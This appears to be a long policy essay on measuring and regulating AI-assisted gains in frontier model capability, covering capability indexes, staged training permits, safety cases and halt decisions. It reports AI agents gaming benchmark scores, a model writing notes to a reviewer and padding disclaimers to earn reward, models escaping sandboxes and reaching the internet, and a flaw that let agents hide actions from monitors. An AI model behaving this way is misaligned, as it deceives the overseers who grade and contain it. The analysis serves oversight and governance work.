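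Worse forms of this problem are common among research agents. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents gamed the score when asked to write faster GPU kernels. Their starting agent did so in 55% of cases, the final one in 32%, and the human-engineered one in 39%. The decline is encouraging, particularly since the search never selected for it, but about a third is still a high rate. Gaming also makes faster code harder to judge than it seems, because a measured speedup is meaningful only if someone has verified that the new kernel computes the right numbers on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

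Srikanth and colleagues let each research agent see one set of scores while it worked and graded it on a hidden set, which gave it less opportunity to tune its work to the test. But the search then used the hidden scores to choose among 99 proposals, which made them less trustworthy, so the four outside benchmarks are stronger evidence. On two of the four, an earlier version of the harness did better than the final one, so some of the later improvements didn't help everywhere.

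Mistakes can also make a change look too weak. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, and they stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, when the final loss wasn't yet clear. The company suspects these mistakes led them to abandon some good ideas. An agent may also misjudge how its own change will scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026), which trains agents to set up compute-intensive experiments using the results of ones that need less compute, reports that before this training, the agent extrapolated a trend in pretraining settings disastrously far.

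People make all of these mistakes, and they publish their successes more often than their failures. METR notes that the speedrun's records leave out failed attempts by both humans and agents. Missing failures are easier to correct for in an agent's work, because the software can log every attempt, while a human researcher who has spent a year trying ideas can seldom say exactly how many failed. Prime Intellect released the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs, and Zhou and colleagues' system recorded every request and result.

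A regulator could require the complete log of the agent's search along with the proposed change. The log would show how many candidates the agent had tried. The developer could then repeat the comparison with new random seeds, on text not used in the search, and at model sizes the agent hadn't tried. A human proposal chosen from only a few attempts would need less correction for luck, but it would still need testing at just as many model sizes.

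## What measurement after training found in Claude Mythos Preview

A pilot run can test a single change to a training recipe, but a frontier model also reflects its size, its data, human ideas and a lot of AI help spread across the work. In spring 2026, Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview after training, found it well above the company's earlier trend, and tried to establish whether AI had caused the jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is probably the most detailed public account of such an attempt. It shows fairly clearly that there was a jump, but the evidence about the cause is much weaker, and outsiders can't check most of it.

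### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index by adding its own test results. The data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Many models have results on only some of the benchmarks, so the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A common form is

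expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The method becomes imprecise when nearly all the benchmarks are easy for the model. Suppose a is 0.2. If a benchmark's difficulty is 20 points below the model's capability, the expected score is 98.2%, and a model 5 points more capable would be expected to score 99.3%. A few flawed questions could hide that difference. If the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability, the same 5 points would raise the expected score from 50% to 73%. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's capability level, so only a few could help estimate that level precisely.

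To estimate the error, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. In a later update, it reported Mythos Preview's highest score as 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The interval measures how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how the score would change if someone wrote more hard ones. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

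### The bend in the trend

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its own models' scores over time, using only the best configuration of each model and leaving out any model that didn't improve on the previous best. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 would mean that the rate of improvement hadn't changed.

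Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The range includes a doubling, which is Anthropic's threshold, so whether the rate appears to have doubled depends on the breakpoint.

The higher figure is very sensitive to small errors because the later line covers only two months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the Mythos Preview results on 7 April. A 3-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change a slope drawn between those two models by about 18 points a year. An earlier breakpoint spreads the same jump over more time and more models, which makes the slope lower and less sensitive to such errors.

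One outside analysis used the higher ratio to argue that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two, since two months at 4.3 times the old rate equal 8.6 months at the old rate. But the scores read off Anthropic's chart in the same analysis show a jump of about 8 points, which is roughly six months of progress at the old rate.

The system card for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, allows a better estimate. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress, at the trend's rate, in two months. This estimate still depends on Mythos Preview's uncertain score, but not on a slope fitted to two models.

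To test whether a few odd results caused the bend, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under these tests but also concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The direction of the change therefore seems much more reliable than its size. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The card gives no figures from this check.

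The bend is compatible with the lack of a recent speedup in Epoch's index. Anthropic's line follows one company, which can improve faster than usual by overtaking its rivals while the industry's best model keeps improving at the usual rate. The two indexes also use different tests, and a company may put more effort into the abilities that its internal benchmarks measure. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and got a smaller jump, but his conversion may contain errors because his score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

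### Whether AI caused the jump

Anthropic treats the slope ratio as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, reasoning that AI can't have sped up progress if overall progress hasn't sped up. This works only if the other inputs hold steady. If compute had grown more slowly that year, a large gain from AI could have offset the slowdown and left the trend unchanged.

The trend did bend, and Anthropic's most direct evidence about the cause comes from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made these advances without significant aid from the AI models available at the time, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the research are commercially sensitive.

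Interviews can probably establish who had a particular idea. They are less reliable for estimating how much AI sped up related work, such as coding experiments or analysing results, because METR has found that developers can misjudge this. Anthropic's claim also covers only "the gains we can identify", and Anthropic doesn't say what share of the jump those gains explain.

Anthropic also points out that the bend reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. Even if AI caused the bend, the bend would be weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview itself can speed up research. This is a reasonable defence under Anthropic's threshold, which concerns what a model can do for later development. It would fail under a gain threshold, because G measures the help that earlier models gave in building the new one.

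Staff surveyed by Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic estimates that such a gain speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs compute to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

A simple formula shows what that implies:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e

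Here e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a 40-fold productivity gain, which implies an e of about 0.19. At that elasticity, the fourfold gain from the survey would speed up progress by about 1.3 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the same fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which implies an e of about 0.4. Doubling progress would then take a gain of only about 5.6-fold.

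The survey was also imprecise. It was an opt-in poll on the company's Slack, where staff chose from a fixed list of answers, and the example in the question may have influenced them. More importantly for a gain threshold, the question was about help from Mythos Preview, which couldn't help anyone until a working version existed. Earlier models presumably helped less, so the survey gives at most a loose upper bound on how much AI helped build Mythos Preview.

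Anthropic investigated several claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were reliable execution of an approach a person had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

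These findings are a good reason to distrust early reports of AI breakthroughs. But Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed or claimed. These cases also concern work done by Mythos Preview, not the work that went into creating it.

Of Anthropic's four arguments, only the interviews directly address how much of the gain came from AI. Suppose a regulator had set the limit at 5 index points and used the old trend to estimate capability without AI help. Mythos Preview would have exceeded the limit by 0.8 points. If the staff interviewed are right that human research explains the jump, the gain from AI was well under the limit. The regulator's decision would have depended almost entirely on private testimony from the developer's staff.

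Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below its threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

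Anthropic's automated research tests were no longer useful because the model beat the best human results on them. The company instead listed failures from everyday use, including a case where the model reran identical code hoping for a lucky measurement. These failures are evidence about how fast the next model might arrive, but they provide little evidence about what caused the jump to this one.

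### Who could check the explanation

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic published the card. Anthropic writes that it gave external reviewers more detail about the human research advance, but it doesn't name them or report whether they accepted the explanation.

An external partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, test and implement those four. The result shows that Mythos Preview was much better at research than its predecessor, but outside testing of the finished model couldn't show who had devised its training recipe.

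To check the cause, a reviewer would have needed records of the research itself. These might include the date of the main idea, the pilot runs that tested it, and logs of what AI systems contributed at each step. The public has no such records for Mythos Preview.

### The models that followed

If AI had started a feedback loop, later models should have moved further and further above the old line. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In the model's card, Anthropic placed it about 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the margin of error.

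The table gives the scores Anthropic published for its later models. The distances for the last three are approximate because they come from extending the old line at 13.6 points a year. Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, which shifts all the scores slightly.

| Model | Published in 2026 | Index score | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 5.8 |
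| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | about 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | about 6 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | about 5 |

The May scores are the least certain because Anthropic used only 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 at earlier launches. On the same 11 evaluations, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3.

Neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 changed the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that improve on the previous best. Both models landed on the old trend soon after the jump, which is some evidence against a lasting acceleration. Excluding that evidence is a weakness in the measure.

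Mythos 5 was a better test because it did improve on the previous best. Anthropic found that it was above the old trend line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. At the old rate, capability would have risen about 2.3 points in the two months between the models, and it actually rose 2.4. Anthropic concluded that capability was growing at its old rate from a higher starting point, which doesn't fit compounding acceleration.

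This is good evidence against a very fast feedback loop, but a slower one could have gone undetected. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the gap to the old line could have widened by a few points. Mythos Preview had also been available inside the company for only 15 weeks when Mythos 5 came out, and some of Mythos 5's development probably began before those 15 weeks. A single step up also isn't enough to identify the cause, because one excellent idea would produce the same pattern whether it came from a person or an AI.

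METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the existing trend. However, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and it relied partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

A common explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took it as support for this view that Opus 4.7, from the existing Opus series, stayed on the trend line while the larger Mythos Preview did not. If size explains the jump, the old recipe would also have done better at the larger size, and the gain attributable to AI could be small. Anthropic gives a somewhat different explanation, crediting specific research advances, though both could be true.

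Anthropic describes Opus 5 as the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is about the same size as earlier Opus models, size alone can't explain its score. Anthropic might have applied the same research advance to a smaller model, trained the smaller model on a larger one's output, or benefited from more AI help. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

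Anthropic's wording suggests that its private measures of AI-driven acceleration also moved closer to the threshold. It described the effect of AI help as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress in June, and as "short of" one in July. By November, it was telling investors that it had met its threshold.

There is little evidence yet of where later models fall on the trend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September, does modestly better than Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on biology tests, but biology is only one of the many abilities that go into the index.

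### How late the finding came

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. An early version passed and became available inside the company on 24 February. Training evidently continued after that, since most of the card's evaluations used a later, final version.

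The slope ratio became public on 7 April, six weeks after internal use of the model began. Anthropic may have calculated it sooner, but by the time it was public, staff had been using the model extensively in their daily research. Anthropic later adopted a 14-day wait for newly trained models. Counted from the start of internal use, that wait would have ended around 10 March, four weeks before publication.

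The delay also made the measured jump smaller, because the trend line rises over time. If Anthropic had published the same score on 24 February, the old line would have been about 1.6 points lower, and Mythos Preview would have been about 7.4 points above it instead of 5.8. The correction is probably smaller than that, because the early version may have scored lower than the final one and other models are also used internally before release. A regulator would still do better to date each model from when the developer first had a working version.

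It took longer to learn whether the jump marked a lasting change in the trend. Mythos 5 provided the first test, 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Identifying the cause took even longer, because Anthropic found that it could judge the size of a research contribution more confidently as time passed. A regulator could therefore have known in April that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but would have had to decide how to respond before there was evidence on whether the change would last.

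### Why Anthropic restricted the release

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release mainly because of cybersecurity risks, not because it had found too large a gain from AI help. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic worried that attackers could use the same skill, so it gave access only to a small group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. It states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

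Anthropic responded to the bend in the trend only by continuing to monitor. Staff kept using the model for research, the activity that a gain threshold would most likely have restricted.

This level of capability stayed in limited release only until June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards. Mythos 5 had a slightly higher index score than Mythos Preview.

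### Whether anyone forecast the jump

No published forecast appears to have anticipated the jump. The obvious method was to extend the trend across Anthropic's earlier models, which had been steady for years, but that forecast was 5.8 points too low for Mythos Preview. The next frontier model, Mythos 5, landed almost exactly where the old rate would have predicted when starting from Mythos Preview.

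Anthropic might have had a better forecast in private. It notes that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale, so it may well have tried the main research advance in smaller runs before using it in the full one. If so, it could have used those runs to estimate how much the advance would add, and its records might also have shown how much of the work AI had done. Anthropic has published no such forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether the jump surprised the people who trained the model.

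## Checking and halting while training is under way

A regulator could also permit a run in stages. The developer would train up to an agreed point, evaluators would test the checkpoint, and the run would continue only if the results fell within the range the developer had forecast.

Suppose again that the limit is 5 index points and that the forecasts are 106 for the old recipe and 109 with the AI's change. The permit sets the first check after a tenth of the pretraining compute, when the developer expects a score of 99, give or take 2. The run continues if the checkpoint scores 98, but a score of 103 stops it until someone can explain the result.

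If the forecasts were 4 points too low for both recipes, the new recipe's gain is as expected. The developer can check this by training the old recipe to the same point, at a tenth of the cost of a second full run. If the old recipe scores 100 instead of the expected 96, the gain is still 3 points and the run can continue. If it scores 96, the gain is 7 points and the regulator has a good reason to halt. This comparison misses diffuse help and any change that acts late in training, such as new data for the final phase, but it's probably the cheapest way to measure a recipe's effect in a full-size model.

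### What remains to forecast

A checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model, so a forecast made from it only has to extrapolate the effect of the remaining data. The two invented scaling laws that matched the same pilot runs predicted final losses of 1.80 and 1.72 for a run with a million times the pilot's compute. After a tenth of the training text, they would predict 1.85 and 1.79. The developer could measure which law was closer before paying for the other nine-tenths of the run. Its new forecast would cover a tenfold increase in data, whereas the pilot forecast covered a thousandfold increase in both data and parameters.

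Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint taken before then looks worse than a model that finished training on the same amount of text. To correct for this, the developer can copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little further while lowering its learning rate, and then test it. Meanwhile, training on the original can be paused or continue.

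Forecasts made during a run can still miss sudden changes, as Zhao and colleagues found with runs that were about to fail, so the spacing of the checks matters. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended this close spacing with the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. That ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and a dangerous one might appear over a threefold increase or less.

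Under a doubling rule, the last checks before the end would come at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the run, leaving the second half without a check until the end. Scheduling checks by effective compute suits a gain threshold, because a run with a more efficient recipe would reach each check sooner. But the developer would need to know the efficiency multiplier of the AI's change to set that schedule, and that is much of what the regulator is trying to find out. It would be easier to enforce checks at fixed shares of the run's compute, with an extra check whenever the loss falls outside its forecast range.

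A checkpoint from pretraining can also look much weaker than the model it will become. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, post-training alone more than quadrupled the small model's score. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI dealt with this by fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities before testing them. A regulator could ask for checkpoints from both recipes to be given the same short post-training, so that the tests understate their capabilities by a similar amount.

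The result would still be a lower bound, since a short course can't match a full one, and the AI's change might especially improve how a model responds to long reinforcement learning. Zvi adds in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so thresholds need a margin. This is another reason to require separate permission for post-training and checks during reinforcement learning.

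Developers already do some testing during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the company policies it compared typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after release. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its o1 models from different stages of training.

### Repeated post-training

Staged permits are hardest to apply when training has no clear end. A developer can put one base model through several rounds of reinforcement learning and get a new model from each, as OpenAI hopes to do with the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A round may start from a model that people already use, so it falls between one model and the next. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, AiNews reported that model updates were becoming more frequent and less reliant on major new training runs. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted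 in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the newest capabilities come mostly from more post-training on long tasks, using computing clusters that companies already had.

Requiring a permit for each base model would therefore miss much of the progress, and requiring one for each release would miss models that are never released. OpenAI says the model that drove the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research model that it never intended to release.

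One option is to require the developer to get a new permit once reinforcement learning has used a set number of FLOP since the last check, much as MIRI's draft treaty caps post-training compute. Inspectors can verify compute use without testing the model, but a more efficient training method would produce a larger capability gain within the same limit.

A rise in measured capability is more directly related to the threshold. OpenAI already has a duty of this kind for its safety reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its reports on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities, and must consider at least every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. However, the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal ones only for some risks.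 Someone also has to run the tests often enough to notice a rise in capability.

A regulator could also require a new permit when the developer adds an AI-proposed method or dataset, or when a model moves into wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before it goes to customers. The first review would be a natural point for a gain check, because employees may then use the model to build its successor. But that review would come too late for a model that does AI research while still in the research stage.

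Whatever the trigger, the regulator has to add up the gains across training rounds. Suppose a developer runs four rounds of reinforcement learning on one base model, and each adds 2 points, of which 1.5 come from methods that an AI proposed. No round comes near the limit of 5, but the final model has a total AI-attributable gain of 6. The permit should therefore be tied to the base model and include a running total, and the developer should need a new permit when the total approaches the limit. Combining this with a compute allowance seems most workable, because inspectors can check compute continuously and the allowance limits how much a model can change between capability tests.

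The checks would have to speed up with the training. Hammond calculated from a simple extrapolation of release dates that a new frontier model would appear roughly every day by January 2027, though he questioned whether daily releases made sense. He proposed artificial "buffers" between steps in capability to give researchers time to study one model before the next arrives. A staged permit would create such a buffer if it set a minimum time between checks.

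### How developers halted training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026. The shortest interruption came in February, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff returned to a checkpoint from before the model picked up these habits, changed the environments (the tasks and scoring rules it was training on), and resumed. The company lost three days of training.

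By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could game, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them. A freeze like this would also help with forecasting capabilities, because a forecast loses its basis if the training tasks keep changing.

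After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, to improve its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it held back some larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Before going ahead with the largest run, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. This is close to a staged permit, except that OpenAI granted it to itself and assessed behaviour, not the size of a capability gain.

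Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects when a model probes or escapes its test environment. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier.

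After an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap the agent had used, and attacking its own system further to look for other gaps. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

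OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, ending an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. It explained the restart publicly on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company therefore set the conditions for ending the pause and judged whether it had met them.

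Concerns about security and behaviour prompted all of these halts. Neither company reported stopping because a model had gained too much capability, from AI assistance or anything else. Capability did play some part in August, when OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. But the concern was how capable the model was, and OpenAI didn't attribute any part of it to AI assistance.

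The halts show that developers can interrupt reinforcement learning and restart it within days or weeks. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop because a checkpoint performed better than forecast, since a company would normally regard that as good news.

The September incident also shows how a halt can go wrong. In August, OpenAI had said that when its monitors raised the most serious kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, the run failed to stop automatically, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A permit would need to specify who can stop a run, and inspectors should test the shutdown before training starts.

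### Safety cases for continuing a run

OpenAI's September proposal would require safety cases before a reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

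The guidelines in OpenAI's proposal cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical safeguards. To keep training from rewarding bad behaviour, developers would use AI agents and manual review to clean the training tasks, and would penalise attempts to cheat. They would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which a run can't proceed. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it.

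Developers would also have to attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from frontier runs, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and run live monitoring that can pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

The containment tests depend on a forecast of how capable the run will make the model, though none of the safeguards in this account is such a forecast. If a checkpoint fails to break out of a sandbox, that is good evidence about the checkpoint, but the finished model may be better at breaking out. The developer therefore has to assume that the rest of the run won't add too much ability. A safety case could state this assumption as a range of expected scores. If a checkpoint scored above the range, the case would be invalid until the developer had repeated the containment tests with the stronger model.

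The September pause followed this logic for a different assumption. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI paused the run when the first assumption failed. The written case made it clear which claim was false, though it didn't prevent the escape.

Adding a capability range would keep the safety case valid if the model turned out stronger than expected. To enforce a gain threshold, the regulator would also need the forecast for the old recipe and the log of AI-proposed changes.

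Zvi, who follows the companies closely, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full adoption of OpenAI's guidelines would be a very large improvement, though he wasn't sure it would be enough. One reason for doubt is that tests of behaviour have missed serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways existing evaluations hadn't covered. Capability is easier to test, since a model usually has to solve hard problems to score well, but capability tests can also miss an ability that nobody thought to test.

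### Objections to stopping partway

The most common objection is cost. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said that investigating the July attack probably took between $4 million and $15 million of compute. Idle chips could cost more. At the rate in the draft treaty's notes, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 16,000 H100 chips for ten weeks. If the developer had no other use for the chips, a two-week halt would waste chip time equal to a fifth of what the whole run needs.

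Developers can usually find other uses for their computing capacity during a halt. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during the August halt. Under a staged permit, a developer that stops at the first check has also spent only a tenth of its pretraining budget. A company that finds a fault early may have to go back only a few days, as Anthropic did in February.

Competition is a harder objection to answer, because a company that stops alone may merely fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled that commitment back in February 2026. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the situation is now dangerous enough that a company is better off stopping even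 if no one else does, and that one company's halt makes it easier for others to follow. He accepts that this depends on the level of danger. Zvi wasn't ready to agree in August, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. A legal requirement would avoid most of the dispute within one country, since every developer there would face the same checks.

Another objection is that someone could steal the paused model's checkpoint, or staff could use it for AI research while training is on hold. The regulator can reduce this risk by halting use as well as training, as OpenAI did in September when it also paused evaluation and tool use. A checkpoint from early in the run is also less capable than the finished model, so a security failure would matter less. This advantage shrinks as the run goes on, and near the end of reinforcement learning, a halt leaves the regulator with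 almost the same problem as a finished model over the limit.

Finally, the checks depend on how much access the regulator has. The developer picks the training data, runs the chips and knows when the tests will come, so it could hold back a powerful change until after the last test. Outsiders would need to see the training logs and code changes, and ideally would choose some of the checkpoints themselves without notice. AI Futures Project proposes giving several independent assessors the same access as employees and combining their estimates using the same weights for every company. It expects companies to press the assessors to find little risk, and it warns that a government could use such subjective judgements against a company it disliked. Agreeing on fixed score ranges before the run would leave less room for such pressure or misuse.

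Outside reviewers can get this kind of inside access, but so far only with the company's consent. METR and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Under a staged permit, they would have to do so before the run could continue.

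## How forecast error changes which runs should be permitted

Pilot forecasts, checkpoint tests and measurements of finished models can all be wrong, so a regulator needs a rule for acting on uncertain results. The rule must account for how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is. A 10% chance of exceeding the threshold might be acceptable if the worst outcome were a wasted training run, but far too high if it were a catastrophe.

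### When refusing is better than training and testing

Imagine that the regulator has only two options. It can refuse the run, or it can let the developer train the model, test it, and lock it away if the gain is over the limit. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the model exceeds the threshold.
- v is the value lost by a false refusal. This may only be the cost of a delay, since the developer can return with better evidence.
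- h is the harm from an over-threshold model existing, for example through theft or escape before anyone locks it away.
- c is the cost of training a model that nobody may use.

A refusal loses v if the model would have stayed under the limit, so its average cost is (1 − p)v. Training and testing loses h + c if the model turns out to be over the limit, for an average cost of p(h + c). Refusing is therefore better when

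p(h + c) > (1 − p)v

which is the same as p > v / (v + h + c). If h + c is nine times v, an invented ratio, the regulator should refuse whenever p exceeds 10%. This assumes that tests of the finished model are always right.

### The same forecast with a different error

In another invented case, the limit is 6 index points and the pilot runs forecast a gain of 3. The forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The limit is one standard deviation above the forecast, so p is about 16% and the regulator should refuse.

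With a standard deviation of 1 point, the limit is three standard deviations away, p is about 0.1%, and the regulator should permit the run. Better pilot runs reversed the decision without changing the predicted gain, because they made a large error less likely. Any standard deviation below about 2.3 points would have reversed it. The earlier extrapolation from two small pilot sizes had a standard error equivalent to about 1.6 points, which would give a p of roughly 3%.

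Better pilots may also change the forecast. If they cut the standard deviation from 3 to 1, the regulator can permit the run as long as the new forecast is below 4.7 points. Given the original forecast and its error, the chance of that is about 73%. Averaged over the pilots' possible results, the better decision is worth about two-thirds of v. The regulator should ask for the pilots if they cost less than that, including the cost of delay.

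The 0.1% figure depends on the assumption that forecast errors are normally distributed, which makes large errors extremely rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the scaling law breaks down before full size, and a 30% chance of a crossing if it does. Then p is at least 1.5%, however closely the pilots agree. More runs at the same small sizes wouldn't help much, but a larger pilot or an early checkpoint might.

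### Most refusals may be false

When few proposed runs would cross the threshold, refusing those flagged by even a fairly good forecast stops mostly harmless runs. Suppose 5 of every 100 would cross it, and the forecast correctly flags 70% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Refusing every flagged run would then stop, on average, 3.5 runs that would have crossed the threshold (5 × 0.7) and 19 that would not have (95 × 0.2), so about five in six refusals would be mistaken.

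Those refusals can still be worthwhile. If h + c is nine times v, stopping the 3.5 true cases prevents 31.5v in losses, while stopping the 19 harmless runs forgoes 19v. The table compares this policy with three others, again using invented numbers.

| Policy for 100 runs | False refusals | Over-threshold models trained | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit and test every run | 0 | 5 | 45v |
| Refuse the flagged runs | 19 | 1.5 | 32.5v |
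| Refuse flagged runs, using a forecast that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 4.75 | 0.5 | 9.25v |
| Refuse every run | 95 | 0 | 95v |

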